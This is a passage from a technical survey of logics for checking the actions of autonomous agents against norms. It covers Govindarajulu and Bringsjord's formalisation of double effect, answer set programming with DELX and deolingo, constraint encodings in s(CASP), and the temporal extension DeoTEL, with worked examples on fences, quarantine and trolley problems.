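The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle for actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalise it in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. An action complies if it meets these conditions:

- F1: The action is not forbidden.
- F2: Its net utility up to a chosen time horizon exceeds a threshold γ.
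- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect.
- F3b: The agent does not intend any bad effect.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

(The printed formula for F1 seems to contain an extra negation, so the list follows the condition as stated in words.) An informal fifth condition requires that the agent would rather not have to act at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave it out because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

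F4 needs a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means to it.

They test the conditions on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people on a track. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5.

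If the third person is removed from the first scenario, switching still saves the two people, so the death is a side effect. In the second scenario, there is then nobody to stop the trolley, so the death counts as a means and pushing fails F4. This matches the standard verdicts on these cases. The reported times are:

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
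| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result | compliant | fails F4 |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, which brings the total to about 4.2 seconds.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of "means" far from perfect. One problem is that it tests whether a person was needed, not whether the harm to that person was needed. Suppose a nurse treats a patient and catches an infection before the patient recovers. Because the patient would have died without the nurse, the infection counts as a means to the recovery. A robot that sends the nurse therefore fails F4.

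The tests also provide little evidence about F3a and F3b, because the scenarios determine the agent's intentions and could not give it a bad one. The axioms state that the agent ought to save the two people and believes that it ought to, and a rule of the calculus then derives that it intends to save them.

Intentions are the main obstacle to checking a real system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only the other car complies, although their actions and utilities are the same. A checker therefore needs access to the system's intentions. If the system is a black box, the checker would have to rely on the system to report them honestly.

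For a planner, the explicit goal can serve as the intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a check in which a bad effect counts as a means if one step of the plan requires it and a later step produces the good effect. The two steps need not be connected, so this test could also reject harmless plans. An agent that only maximises a reward, like the merchant, has no explicit goal, so their sketch for such agents adds goal states to the model. They did not run either version.

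### Termination and use with real agents

SPINdle always finishes, but provers for first-order and higher-order logic may not. For these logics, no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it is provable. If a statement has no proof, the search may continue until it reaches a time limit. Sledgehammer timed out when Benzmüller and colleagues used it to try to derive a contradiction from the data protection norms in E. The time-out did not establish whether the norms were consistent, but Nitpick showed that they were by finding a model.

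How a checker interprets a time-out affects safety. Under the 2006 rule, a robot that finds no proof of permissibility does not act. Under F1 and F3b, an action passes if the prover cannot show that it is forbidden or that the agent intends harm. If an action is provably forbidden but the prover times out before finding the proof, a checker that treats the time-out as "not provable" will approve the action.

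A narrower logic can avoid the problem. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) provides procedures for Horty's logic that return a certificate for valid and invalid formulas alike. LogiKEy can also benefit from a restricted logic, because it translates some decidable problems into decidable fragments of HOL, which Isabelle passes to specialised solvers.

LogiKEy and DCEC do not seem to have been used to check a learned policy, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a component that would assess an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out, but leave its deployment to future work. Their larger case study verifies Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. It uses quantification over purposes and properties, which DDL cannot express, but does not check any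 agent's behaviour.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie 2026) proposes using a different proof assistant, Lean 4, to check the actions of financial agents at runtime. An AI model translates a firm's rules into Lean, and an action goes ahead only if Lean proves that it satisfies them. Rashie claims near-absolute certainty and delays of microseconds. However, the proof doesn't show that the model translated the rules correctly. In a normative deadlock, where every available action violates some rule, such a system also blocks every action without indicating which violation is least bad.

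## Norms in answer set programming and equilibrium logic

Rules in answer set programming (ASP) can contain variables and "or", which DDL lacks. The solver always finishes if the rules concern a finite number of objects, whereas provers for first-order and higher-order logic may never finish. In *deolingo*, Cabalar and Moar list train scheduling, planning and robotics among the existing uses of ASP, so a designer could add norms to a program that already plans an agent's actions.

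### Rules and answer sets

An ASP rule has the form "head ← body" and means that the head holds if everything in the body holds. The head may contain alternatives joined by "or" (∨). A rule without a body is a fact, and one without a head is a constraint, which excludes every answer in which its body holds.

ASP has two negations. Explicit negation, ¬p, means there is evidence that p is false, and default negation, "not p", means there is no evidence for p. If p stands for "the company paid its tax", ¬p requires proof that the company did not pay, while "not p" only requires that there is no evidence that it did. When there is no evidence either way, both "not p" and "not ¬p" hold.

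Cabalar and Moar illustrate the rules with a lamp, here in slightly different notation:

1. power_on
2. hit
3. light_on ← power_on, not broken
4. broken ∨ not broken ← hit

The power is on and somebody has hit the bulb. The light is on if the power is on and there is no evidence that the bulb is broken. Hitting the bulb may or may not break it.

Line 3 draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence, and another rule might still supply that evidence. ASP therefore defines its answers by guessing a set of statements, T, and checking it. The check uses a simplified program called the reduct:

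1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not p" for some p in T.
2. Delete every rule whose head contains "not p" for some p outside T.
3. Delete all remaining expressions of the form "not p".

T is an answer set if it satisfies every rule of the reduct and no smaller part of T does.

The set T = {power_on, hit, light_on} is an answer set. Since T does not contain "broken", line 4 disappears and line 3 becomes "light_on ← power_on". All three statements are then necessary. The other answer set is {power_on, hit, broken}. If "light_on" were added to it, the resulting set would fail the check, because "broken" removes line 3 and no other rule supports the light being on.

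### Equilibrium models

The reduct is an operation on the text of a program and works only for rules of this shape. Equilibrium logic, which David Pearce introduced in 1996, gives the same answers for programs and extends the definition to arbitrary formulas. Its models are pairs ⟨H, T⟩, where T contains everything that the model assumes and H, a subset of T, contains the part that it proves. The main conditions are:

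- p holds if p is in H.
- "not A" holds if A fails even when everything in T counts as proved.
- "If A, then B" holds if B holds or A fails, both in ⟨H, T⟩ and in ⟨T, T⟩.

An equilibrium model is a pair ⟨T, T⟩ that satisfies all the formulas, provided that no ⟨H, T⟩ with a smaller H also satisfies them. If such a pair exists, T contains an unproved assumption.

For the lamp, suppose that T contains all four statements: the power is on, the bulb is hit, the bulb is broken and the light is on. If we remove "light_on" from H, the pair still satisfies every line, because "not broken" fails whenever "broken" is in T. The assumption that the light is on therefore has no proof, and T is not an equilibrium model.

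*Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues, 2019) extended equilibrium logic so that explicit negation can apply to whole formulas. An atom can then be true, false or neither. Deontic equilibrium logic with explicit negation (DELX), which Cabalar and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this version.

### The weak axiom D

DELX adds two atoms for every atom p: Op for "p is obligatory" and Fp for "p is forbidden". No built-in rule derives p from Op, so the logic can represent an obligation that the agent has not met. Because an atom can be neither true nor false, DELX distinguishes several cases:

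| Status | Obligation of p | Prohibition of p |
|---|---|---|
| fulfilled | Op and p | Fp and ¬p |
| violated | Op and ¬p | Fp and p |
| non-fulfilled | Op and not p | Fp and not ¬p |
| undetermined | Op, not p, not ¬p | Fp, not p, not ¬p |

Standard deontic logic never allows Op and Fp together. DELX replaces this axiom D with a weaker constraint:

⊥ ← Op, Fp, not p, not ¬p

The symbol ⊥ stands for an empty head. The constraint prevents p from being both obligatory and forbidden only while there is no information about whether p holds. If p is true, the agent has violated the prohibition, and if p is false, it has violated the obligation. Cabalar and colleagues argue that the two norms can coexist once p is known to be true or false, because the agent has already made the decision on which they conflict.

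### The cottage by the sea

Cabalar and colleagues encode the holiday cottage as follows, where f is "there is a fence", w is "there is a white fence" and s is "the cottage is by the sea":

1. Ff
2. Ow ← f, Ff
3. Of ← s
4. f ← w
5. Of ← Ow

Lines 4 and 5 express that a white fence is a fence, both in fact and as an obligation. For a cottage by the sea, the results are:

| The fence | Answer set | Violated norm |
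|---|---|---|
| no decision yet | none | none |
| built (f) | {s, f, Ff, Of, Ow} | the ban on fences |
| explicitly absent (¬f) | {s, ¬f, Ff, Of} | the seaside obligation |

Before the owner decides whether to build the fence, a ban and an obligation both apply with no ranking between them, and the weak axiom excludes the only candidate answer set. Building the fence makes the program consistent again. The answer set then contains the ban and the duty to make the fence white. That duty remains undetermined until someone records the colour.

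If the priority between the ban and the seaside rule is missing, the mistake goes unnoticed in DDL. In DELX, the same mistake means that the program has no answer set before the owner decides, and that there is a violation whatever the owner then does.

The violated ban can also trigger further norms. Suppose anyone who builds a forbidden fence must pay a fine, written as the rule "O(pay) ← Ff, f". DELX derives the obligation to pay because Ff still holds. Some other systems restore consistency by withdrawing the ban once there is a fence, so they cannot derive this obligation.

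Even inland, the answer set for a built fence contains Of, because line 5 derives it from the duty to have a white fence. The gentle murder has the same structure, and a corresponding rule would produce an obligation to kill. The weak axiom makes this obligation harmless for the rest of the program, but reporting it to a user would still be odd. A designer can leave the rule out, since DELX does not derive O(kill) from O(kill gently) by itself.

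### Conflicts that the weak axiom leaves open

A violation restores consistency only for the atom it concerns. *A Preliminary Study on Deontic Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2022) gives the example of a considerate murderer. Killing the witness is forbidden, and so is offering cigarettes, but anyone who kills the witness must offer the witness a cigarette. If the murderer kills the witness and it is not known whether a cigarette was offered, there is no answer set, so a checker would return no verdict, even on the killing.

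Their remedy is to assume that agents normally obey:

- p ← Op, not ¬p
- ¬p ← Fp, not p

The program then has two answer sets, one with a cigarette and one without, and both contain the violated ban on killing. These rules suit a planner that looks for acceptable behaviour, but they are dangerous in a checker. If the merchant fights the bandits and the program has no rule that fighting is not negotiating, the checker uses the first rule to derive that the merchant negotiated.

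Complete information also prevents this kind of failure. Neufeld's software adds every missing state label as false, and the weak axiom cannot apply to an atom whose truth value is known, so a conflict about such a label appears as a violation instead of a missing answer set. A designer who relies on missing answer sets to find contradictory norms should therefore test the norm base without the negated labels that the software adds.

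### Exceptions and permissions

Cabalar and colleagues note that in the original version of the cottage case, a fence by the sea is permitted, not obligatory. This makes the ban a default, which they write as two rules:

- Ff ← not ¬Ff
- ¬Ff ← s

The literal ¬Ff is an explicit permission. Inland, there is no evidence of a permission, so the ban holds. By the sea, the permission blocks the ban, and an owner who builds a fence violates nothing. The duty to make the fence white doesn't apply there either, because Cabalar and colleagues impose it only when the ban is violated.

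To make the fence obligatory by the sea, a designer can keep both rules and add "Of ← s". For the fence itself, this gives the same result as ranking the seaside rule above the ban in DDL. DELX has no separate list of priorities, so the designer has to write the exception into the rules.

If the ban is an ordinary fact, an explicit permission contradicts it, and no answer set exists even after the owner has built the fence. DELX does not allow Fp and ¬Fp to hold together, although the weak axiom allows Op and Fp to do so.

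Agents can also use permissions as conditions for acting. A cautious neighbour follows the rule "f ← ¬Ff" and builds a fence only with explicit permission. An adventurous one follows "f ← not Ff" and builds unless there is evidence of a ban. If both learn of a ban, the adventurous neighbour withdraws the conclusion to build, while the cautious one never had a reason to build. A designer can impose the cautious attitude on a whole set of actions by making each one forbidden unless permitted, or the adventurous attitude by making each one permitted unless forbidden.

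Conditional obligations need similar care when the agent has not yet acted. Roderick Chisholm's well-known case, from 1963, has three norms:

- You ought to go and help your neighbours.
- If you go, you ought to tell them that you are coming.
- If you do not go, you ought not to tell them.

If the obligation to tell the neighbours is derived only from the fact "go", it does not arise until the person has gone to help them. DELX therefore defines the conditional obligation O(tell|go) as two rules. The first derives O(tell) from "go", and the second derives it from O(go) as long as there is no evidence that the person is not going. Before any decision, the answer set is {O(go), O(tell)}. Once it is known that the person is not going, it becomes {¬go, O(go), F(tell)}. The duty to help still holds but is violated, and telling the neighbours is now forbidden.

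### Three deontic worlds

A full logic also has to interpret O and F in front of complex formulas. DELX does this with three "deontic worlds" called real, obligatory and forbidden. They differ from the possible worlds of standard deontic logic, which are alternative states of affairs. A deontic world only determines which literal the logic looks up when it evaluates an atom:

| World | p is true if the model contains | p is false if the model contains |
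|---|---|---|
| real | p | ¬p |
| obligatory | Op | ¬Op |
| forbidden | ¬Fp | Fp |

The logic evaluates O(A) by evaluating A in the obligatory world, and F(A) by evaluating A in the forbidden world and swapping true and false. Explicit negation also swaps true and false, and it exchanges the obligatory and forbidden worlds. O(¬p) is therefore true if ¬p is true in the obligatory world, which means that p is false in the forbidden world. This is the case if the model contains Fp, so an obligation of ¬p is equivalent to a prohibition of p.

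With these definitions, every formula of DELX reduces to rules about individual atoms and their obligations and prohibitions. But the reduction can change what a norm seems to mean. For example, O(f → w) becomes Of → Ow, which derives a duty to have a white fence only from a duty to have a fence, not from the presence of one. A contrary-to-duty obligation therefore has to be written as a rule with the fact as its condition, as in line 2 of the cottage program.

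### Translation into ordinary ASP

An ordinary ASP solver can compute the answer sets of a DELX program. The translation turns every atom into the argument of one of three predicates, for what holds, what is obligatory and what is forbidden. For the pacifist merchant, this gives:

```
forbidden(at_danger).
obligatory(negotiate) :- holds(at_danger), holds(attacked).
holds(negotiate) :- holds(attacked), holds(unload).
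:- obligatory(P), forbidden(P), not holds(P), not -holds(P).
```

In this notation, ":-" stands for the arrow and "-" for explicit negation. The last line is the weak axiom, where the variable P stands for any atom. The translation takes linear time, and the complexity class is the same as for ordinary ASP.

Suppose the merchant is in danger, under attack and fighting. The program derives the ban on being in danger, which the merchant has violated, and the obligation to negotiate. That obligation is undetermined because no rule derives "negotiate" or its explicit negation, ¬negotiate. As in DDL, a checker that requires proof of ¬negotiate would miss the second violation.

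A DELX checker can report an obligation as soon as it is non-fulfilled (Op and not p), but a prohibition only if there is evidence of the forbidden thing (Fp and p). The fighting merchant then has two violations, and an agent that leaves file X alone has none, even without the default rule that DDL needed.

Default negation also removes the difficulty with the norm "if the merchant is attacked and does not negotiate, it must report the attack". In ASP, "not negotiate" can be a condition of the rule, so the designer does not need to add an assumption that the merchant failed to negotiate.

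### The solver deolingo

Cabalar and Moar's program deolingo does the translation automatically and passes the result to clingo, a widely used ASP solver. deolingo's input language has operators for obligations, prohibitions, permissions, defaults and each status in the table above. The program breaks complex formulas into atoms, replaces the deontic operators with ordinary predicates, and adds the weak axiom and the rules that link obligations to prohibitions. It then sorts the contents of each answer set into facts, obligations and prohibitions. It also comes as a Python library, so other programs, such as a run-time supervisor, can call it.

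Rules may contain variables. For Pac-Man, one such rule could replace the separate rules that DDL needs for each position on the board. Clingo still generates a copy of the rule for each position, in a step called grounding. Its syntax does not allow obligations about obligations, so the user has to simplify them by hand, for instance by writing Op for O(Op).

deolingo can also print explanations through a companion tool, xclingo. The user attaches a sentence to each rule, and the tool arranges the sentences into a tree that shows how a conclusion follows. For the cottage, the tree traces the permission for a fence back to the fact that the cottage is by the sea. The tree reflects the rules that fired, but the wording comes from the user, so a misleading sentence produces a misleading explanation of a correct derivation.

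When a norm base has no answer set, deolingo normally reports only that it is unsatisfiable. The "--weak" option turns the weak axiom into a weak constraint, which the solver may violate for a penalty. Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints to model obligations that can be overridden. With this option, deolingo returns an answer set and identifies the atom that is both obligatory and forbidden. In the considerate murder, this would show that the cigarette causes the conflict and recover the verdict on the killing.

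Cabalar and Moar demonstrate the system on small examples and give no running times. *Deolingo*, Manteiga Moar's master's thesis behind the system, describes creating a benchmark, reducing grounding and encoding a real normative case. The small examples support the claim that DELX gives sensible answers to known puzzles, but they do not test it on a large norm base or on the behaviour of a trained agent.

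### Obligations with alternatives

The most important objection to DELX is that it cannot express an obligation to do one of two things while leaving the choice open. In DELX, O(p ∨ q) is equivalent to Op ∨ Oq. If a doctor must phone or email a patient, the program has one answer set in which phoning is obligatory and another in which emailing is obligatory.

This need not produce a wrong verdict. If the checker reports a violation only when every answer set contains one, a doctor who phones passes, because the answer set with O(phone) has no violations. A doctor who neither phones nor emails fails, because both answer sets contain a violation. The method also handles a ban on phoning. As long as nobody has phoned, the weak axiom excludes the answer set in which phoning is both obligatory and forbidden, so emailing becomes obligatory.

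A doctor's duty to phone or email a patient can be encoded so that one answer set contains O(phone) and another contains O(email). This encoding fails when another rule states that the doctor is not obliged to phone. The doctor should still be free to choose either method, but ¬O(phone) excludes the first answer set and leaves only O(email). A doctor who phones instead of emailing then fails the check.

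Bans on combinations have the same problem, since F(p ∧ q) is equivalent to Fp ∨ Fq. A ban on drinking and driving becomes a ban on drinking or a ban on driving. If the norm base also contains an explicit permission to drive, it follows in DELX that drinking is forbidden, so a licensed driver who has a beer at home would be in violation.

In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) concede that this treatment of "or" may seem too strong, but defend it with Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to send a letter implies an obligation to send it or burn it, and burning the letter fulfils the second obligation. In DELX, O(send ∨ burn) means only that sending is obligatory or burning is obligatory. This is true because sending is obligatory, so burning the letter fulfils no obligation.

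The reply shows that the equivalence prevents one bad inference, but the equivalence does not help with a norm that offers a real choice, such as the doctor's. The 2023 paper also compares its reading of "or" to free choice permission, in which "you may have coffee or tea" means that you may have either. The equivalences of DELX do not give this reading, because they turn P(p ∨ q) into Pp ∨ Pq, which means that at least one of the two is permitted. A designer who wants to permit either one has to write Pp ∧ Pq.

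Constitutive norms can avoid this problem. The designer can make a new atom "notify" obligatory and add rules that phoning and emailing each count as notifying. Likewise, the designer can forbid an atom "drunk_driving" that follows from drinking and driving together. The checker then gives the right verdicts, with or without the extra permissions. The limitation therefore matters less for checking actions against carefully encoded norms than for deriving new obligations or translating legal text automatically. In automatic translation, an "or" inside an obligation would change its meaning without warning.

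### Programs over standard deontic logic

An earlier paper, *Specifying and reasoning about normative systems in deontic logic programming* (Gonçalves and Alferes, 2012), proposed logic programs in which any formula of standard deontic logic can take the place of an atom. A disjunctive obligation such as O(phone ∨ email) is then a single formula, and adding ¬O(phone) does not make emailing obligatory.

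Unlike ordinary atoms, these formulas are not logically independent. For example, O(phone ∨ email) and O(¬phone) together imply O(email). A stable model is therefore a set of formulas closed under consequence in standard deontic logic. *Deontic Logic Programs* (Gonçalves and Alferes, 2013) treats each formula as an atom and adds a rule for each relevant implication. A prover for standard deontic logic finds the implications, and an ASP solver then computes the stable models. Finding the implications takes exponentially many calls to the prover in general, but simple syntactic checks suffice if the deontic operators apply only to literals.

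Norms remain in force after a simple violation. If the cottage program contains the ban O(¬f) and the rule "Ow ← f", an inland owner who builds a fence is subject to both, and the fact f shows that the ban is violated. A further rule can impose a fine. The arrow is the logic program's own conditional, so it avoids the defect of classical "if".

A contradiction arises when the designer adds that a white fence is necessarily a fence, in the form O(w → f). As in the gentle murder, the duty to have a white fence then implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. Gonçalves and Alferes's translation contains rules that derive every formula in the program from such a contradiction, so the theory would contain every obligation the program mentions, whether or not its condition holds. The list of violations would then be useless. Soldà and colleagues make a similar criticism of a temporal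 system built on the same logic, which cannot handle the gentle murder.

### Norms as constraints in s(CASP)

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents obligations as constraints instead of atoms. An obligation of p excludes every answer set without p, and a prohibition of p excludes every answer set without ¬p. The encoding runs on s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a query without grounding the program first. s(CASP) can also reason about continuous quantities such as time.

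The paper criticises DELX for reducing norms to "mere suggestions", because DELX accepts answer sets in which a cottage by the sea has no fence, or an inland cottage has a fence that is not white. It also reports Cabalar's reply that leaving out the fence by the sea is another way to resolve the dilemma, since that fence is both forbidden and obligatory. This reply assumes that the seaside rule is a norm that conflicts with the ban. If the rule is an exception to the ban, the designer can use a default ban, as above, and DELX then reports a missing fence by the sea as a violation.

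The table compares DELX, using the default ban and the obligation to have a fence by the sea, with the constraints in the paper:

| Situation | Violations in DELX | Constraint encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | none | accepted |
| Inland, white fence | the ban | accepted |
| Inland, brown fence | the ban and the duty to have a white fence | no answer set |
| By the sea, no fence | the seaside obligation | no answer set |
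| By the sea, white fence | none | accepted |

The constraints accept a white fence both inland and by the sea, although only the inland fence breaks a norm. Once there is a fence, the encoding neither enforces nor records the ban. A brown fence leaves no answer set, so the solver can't list the norms involved. The encoding of the gentle murder has the same problem. The criticism of DELX is partly valid for a program that generates plans, which should exclude bad options where it can, but a checker needs to describe behaviour that breaks the norms.

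Chisholm's case shows the loss of information. If the person does not go to help, the constraints give an answer set in which the person neither goes nor tells the neighbours. Not telling them is correct, but nothing in the answer set shows that the person ought to have gone.

The paper partly solves this problem by naming constraints. In its longest example, Jones has borrowed Smith's car and must return it by noon and with about the same battery charge. If Jones falls ill at 8:00 and returns the car at 14:00, the solver records the broken norm by deriving "fail_to_return_by_noon". The other norms continue to apply, so it still checks the battery charge.

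But this works only because the program lists illness as a reason for returning the car late. If Jones is healthy and forgets, no rule supports "fail_to_return_by_noon", and the constraint leaves the program without an answer set, so it yields no other conclusions either. The encoding can therefore report only violations that the designer foresaw and excused.

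## Norms with deadlines and duration

Jones, who must return Smith's car by noon, has done nothing wrong if he still has it at 10:00. A checker has to examine later states to decide whether he breaks the norm. It also has to keep track of duties that arise from past events. Someone who tested positive for a disease on Monday may have to stay at home on Thursday, although Thursday's state contains no record of the test.

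DDL and DELX derive obligations from the facts of a single state, so a designer has to record the history in state labels. DeoTEL, which Soldà and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends DELX to sequences of states, so the history is represented in the logic itself.

### When an agent can fulfil or violate an obligation

Obligations in time differ in when the agent can fulfil or violate them:

| Obligation | Fulfilled | Violated |
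|---|---|---|
| punctual | in the state in which it arises | in the state in which it arises |
| maintenance | in each state up to the deadline | in each state up to the deadline |
| achievement | once, when the agent first does what is required | only at the deadline |

A person who breaks a maintenance obligation on Tuesday still has it on Wednesday and can break it again, whereas a person who misses the deadline of an achievement obligation violates it once.

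Checking punctual obligations requires no memory of earlier states. Neither does checking the norm of wearing a helmet while cycling, because every state shows whether the agent is cycling. The norm "If you test positive, stay in quarantine until you test negative" does require memory, because a test appears only in the state in which it happens.

### Operators for time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a trace, which is a finite or infinite sequence of states. It adds operators to propositional logic, including these:

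| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ○A | A holds in the next state |
| □A | A holds in this state and all later ones |
| ◊A | A holds in this state or some later one |
| A U B | B holds now or later, and A holds in every state before that ("until") |
| A R B | B holds up to and including the first state in which A holds, or forever if A never holds ("release") |

A formula without a temporal operator concerns only the first state, so a norm that always applies needs □ in front.

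In DeoTEL, each state of a trace contains facts, obligations and prohibitions, as in DELX. A temporal answer set is a whole trace that satisfies all the formulas and contains no unproved assumptions. The weak axiom D applies to each state separately, so p can be both obligatory and forbidden in a state only if the truth of p is settled in that state. For example, if killing is always forbidden and Smith kills Jones in the second state, the obligation to kill gently appears only in that state, while the ban holds in every state.

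Default negation can make facts persist:

□( p ∧ not ○¬p → ○p )

If p holds, it continues to hold in the next state unless there is evidence that it will be false there. DeoTEL applies this rule to obligations too.

### The repeater

A repeater is a new atom, Rep(A, S), where A is a formula and S is a set of stopping conditions. Two axioms govern it:

- Derivation: □( Rep(A, S) → A )
- Propagation: □( Rep(A, S) ∧ not ⋁S ∧ not ○¬Rep(A, S) → ○Rep(A, S) )

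The derivation axiom makes A true in every state in which the repeater is in force. The propagation axiom carries the repeater into the next state unless a stopping condition holds now (⋁S means "at least one member of S") or the next state contains ¬Rep(A, S), which cancels the repeater. The original axiom uses a variant of ○ that is automatically true in the last state of a finite trace, because the axiom would otherwise require a state after the last one.

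Soldà and colleagues use repeaters to define both kinds of lasting obligation. Here q is what the agent has to maintain, r is what it has to achieve, and n is the deadline:

- Maintain(q, n) = Rep( O(q), {n} )
- Achieve(r, n) = Rep( (n ∨ r) → O(r), {n, r} )

Maintain produces the obligation O(q) in every state until the deadline. Achieve produces no obligation while the agent waits. If the agent does r before the deadline, O(r) appears in that state and the agent fulfils it. If the deadline arrives first, O(r) appears in the deadline state and the agent violates it. The repeater stops after either outcome, so a checker that counts obligations state by state counts O(r) once.

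Both definitions include the state in which the deadline arrives, because a stopping condition only keeps the repeater out of the next state. A person must therefore still be in quarantine in the state where they test negative.

### A quarantine in four steps

Soldà and colleagues adapt Chisholm's case, in which one ought to help one's neighbours and tell them one is coming, to a pandemic:

- **A:** A person who tests positive must quarantine until a later test is negative.
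- **B:** Anyone who is in quarantine when they test positive must report the quarantine before the negative test.
- **C:** A person who is breaking the duty to quarantine must not report being in quarantine.

Norm A is a maintenance obligation, B is an achievement obligation, and C is a punctual contrary-to-duty prohibition. In DeoTEL they become:

- □( positive → Maintain(quarantine, negative) )
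- □( positive ∧ quarantine → Achieve(report, negative) )
- □( O(quarantine) ∧ ¬quarantine → F(report) )

Suppose a person tests positive in quarantine, stays there for one more step without reporting it, then leaves and later tests negative while still outside. Both repeaters are in force in all four steps:

| Step | Facts | Obligations and prohibitions | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive, quarantine, ¬report | O(quarantine) | none |
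| 2 | quarantine, ¬report | O(quarantine) | none |
| 3 | ¬quarantine, ¬report | O(quarantine), F(report) | O(quarantine) |
| 4 | ¬quarantine, negative | O(quarantine), F(report), O(report) | O(quarantine), and one more that depends on the report |

The missing report is not a violation in steps 1 to 3, because the person still has time. In step 4, the deadline for norm B arrives and reporting becomes obligatory. But the person is outside quarantine, so norm C forbids reporting.

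If nothing in step 4 settles whether the person made a report, the weak axiom D excludes the trace. An answer set covers the whole trace, so the checker also loses its verdict on the absence in step 3. Adding the missing fact restores the answer set:

| Fact added to step 4 | Norm B | Norm C |
|---|---|---|
| report | fulfilled | violated |
| ¬report | violated | fulfilled |

A checker that examines past behaviour can usually supply this fact. A planner can add the rule "report ∨ ¬report", which gives one answer set for each choice. Either way, the person breaks two norms in step 4. Reporting in step 2 would have avoided the dilemma, because the repeater for norm B would have stopped there.

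The dilemma arises only if the duty to quarantine still holds in the state with the negative test. If the duty ended just before that state, the person would not be violating it in step 4, so norm C would not forbid the report. The word "until" in norm A allows either reading. Norm B requires a report "before" the negative test, but its formula also accepts one in the same state.

### Fines, cancellations and exceptions

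A violation can start another repeater. Soldà and colleagues add a fine, which anyone who violates the duty to quarantine must pay by the end of the month:

□( O(quarantine) ∧ ¬quarantine → Achieve(pay, month_end) )

The person violates that duty in steps 3 and 4. Both violations derive the same atom, so one payment after step 4 settles both. But if the person pays in step 3, the repeater stops, and the violation in step 4 starts it again. The number of fines therefore depends on when the person pays. To impose one fine per day of absence, a designer needs a separate atom for each day.

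Repeated triggers cause a similar problem if the designer confuses an event with a lasting condition. In norm B, "positive" should hold only in the state of the test. If it labels every state in which the person is infected, each report made in quarantine is followed by a new duty to report.

The end of a lockdown cancels both original duties:

- □( lockdown_ends → ¬Maintain(quarantine, negative) )
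- □( lockdown_ends → ¬Achieve(report, negative) )

Unlike a deadline, a cancellation takes effect in the state in which it happens. If the lockdown ends in step 4, the duties to quarantine and to report no longer apply in that step, and the dilemma disappears. The violation in step 3 remains, and so does the fine, because no rule cancels it.

These rules can conflict with norm A. If someone tests positive in the state where the lockdown ends, the program derives both Maintain(quarantine, negative) and its explicit negation, so it has no answer set. Adding "not lockdown_ends" to the conditions of norms A and B prevents this.

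An exception suspends a duty without ending it. Soldà and colleagues make norm A defeasible by replacing O(quarantine) inside the repeater with "not P(¬quarantine) → O(quarantine)". The duty then applies unless there is an explicit permission to leave. A second repeater supplies this permission in an emergency:

□( emergency → Rep( P(¬quarantine), {solved} ) )

While the permission lasts, the repeater for norm A stays in force but produces no obligation. Once the emergency is resolved, the obligation returns unless the person has tested negative in the meantime, in which case only another positive test would bring it back.

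The permission to leave quarantine can be used any number of times before it ends. Other permissions, such as the right to return a product within a certain period, can be used only once. The repeater for this right stops either at the deadline or when the product is returned.

### Obligations about temporal formulas

A more direct approach is to put the whole temporal condition inside the obligation, as in O("pay by the end of January"). In *Temporal deontic action logic for the verification of compliance to norms*, Giordano, Martelli and Dupré (2013) add deontic operators to a dynamic version of LTL and combine the result with ASP so that they can check business processes against achievement, maintenance and contrary-to-duty obligations, including obligations with deadlines.

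Soldà and colleagues object that such obligations imply others that nobody stated. Anyone who pays by the end of January has also paid by the end of February, so an obligation to meet the January deadline implies an obligation to meet each later one. Someone who never pays violates all of them, even though a single payment would have fulfilled them all. The number of violations is therefore useless for comparing two courses of action, such as fighting and unloading in the merchant's game.

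However, a checker could count only violations of norms that appear in the norm base and ignore violations of the obligations they imply. The implied obligations can also be useful. If a contract requires a firm to pay by the end of January, an auditor who asks whether it commits the firm to paying by the end of March should get the answer yes. In DeoTEL, Achieve(pay, january_end) and Achieve(pay, march_end) are unrelated atoms, so the first does not imply the second. Soldà and colleagues acknowledge that DeoTEL's limited ability to derive temporal obligations may count as a drawback.

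DeoTEL can cancel obligations only through repeaters, but the system of Giordano and colleagues can also withdraw temporal obligations, so this ability is not a reason to choose one approach over the other either.

A stronger reason to prefer DeoTEL is how it treats dilemmas. Giordano and colleagues' system keeps axiom D of standard deontic logic, so the two norms about the report in step 4 would contradict each other even after the checker knew whether the person had made it. By then the person has already broken a norm, and a checker must be able to represent such cases.

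DeoTEL's syntax allows O in front of a temporal formula, but O distributes over the temporal operators, so O(◊pay) is equivalent to ◊O(pay). An obligation to pay at some time becomes a statement that paying will be obligatory at some time. This is the problem that DELX has with "or", since "at some time" means "now, or in the next state, or in the one after that".

Applying a temporal operator to an obligation doesn't work either. The formula O(quarantine) U negative asserts that the person will eventually test negative, which may never happen. The release formula, negative R O(quarantine), allows the duty to last forever, but equilibrium logic also accepts traces in which the person tests negative at an arbitrary point, because assuming a negative test helps to satisfy the formula. A solver could therefore end the quarantine with an invented test result. A repeater only checks whether the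 deadline has occurred, so assuming a negative test does not help to satisfy it.

### Translation into temporal ASP

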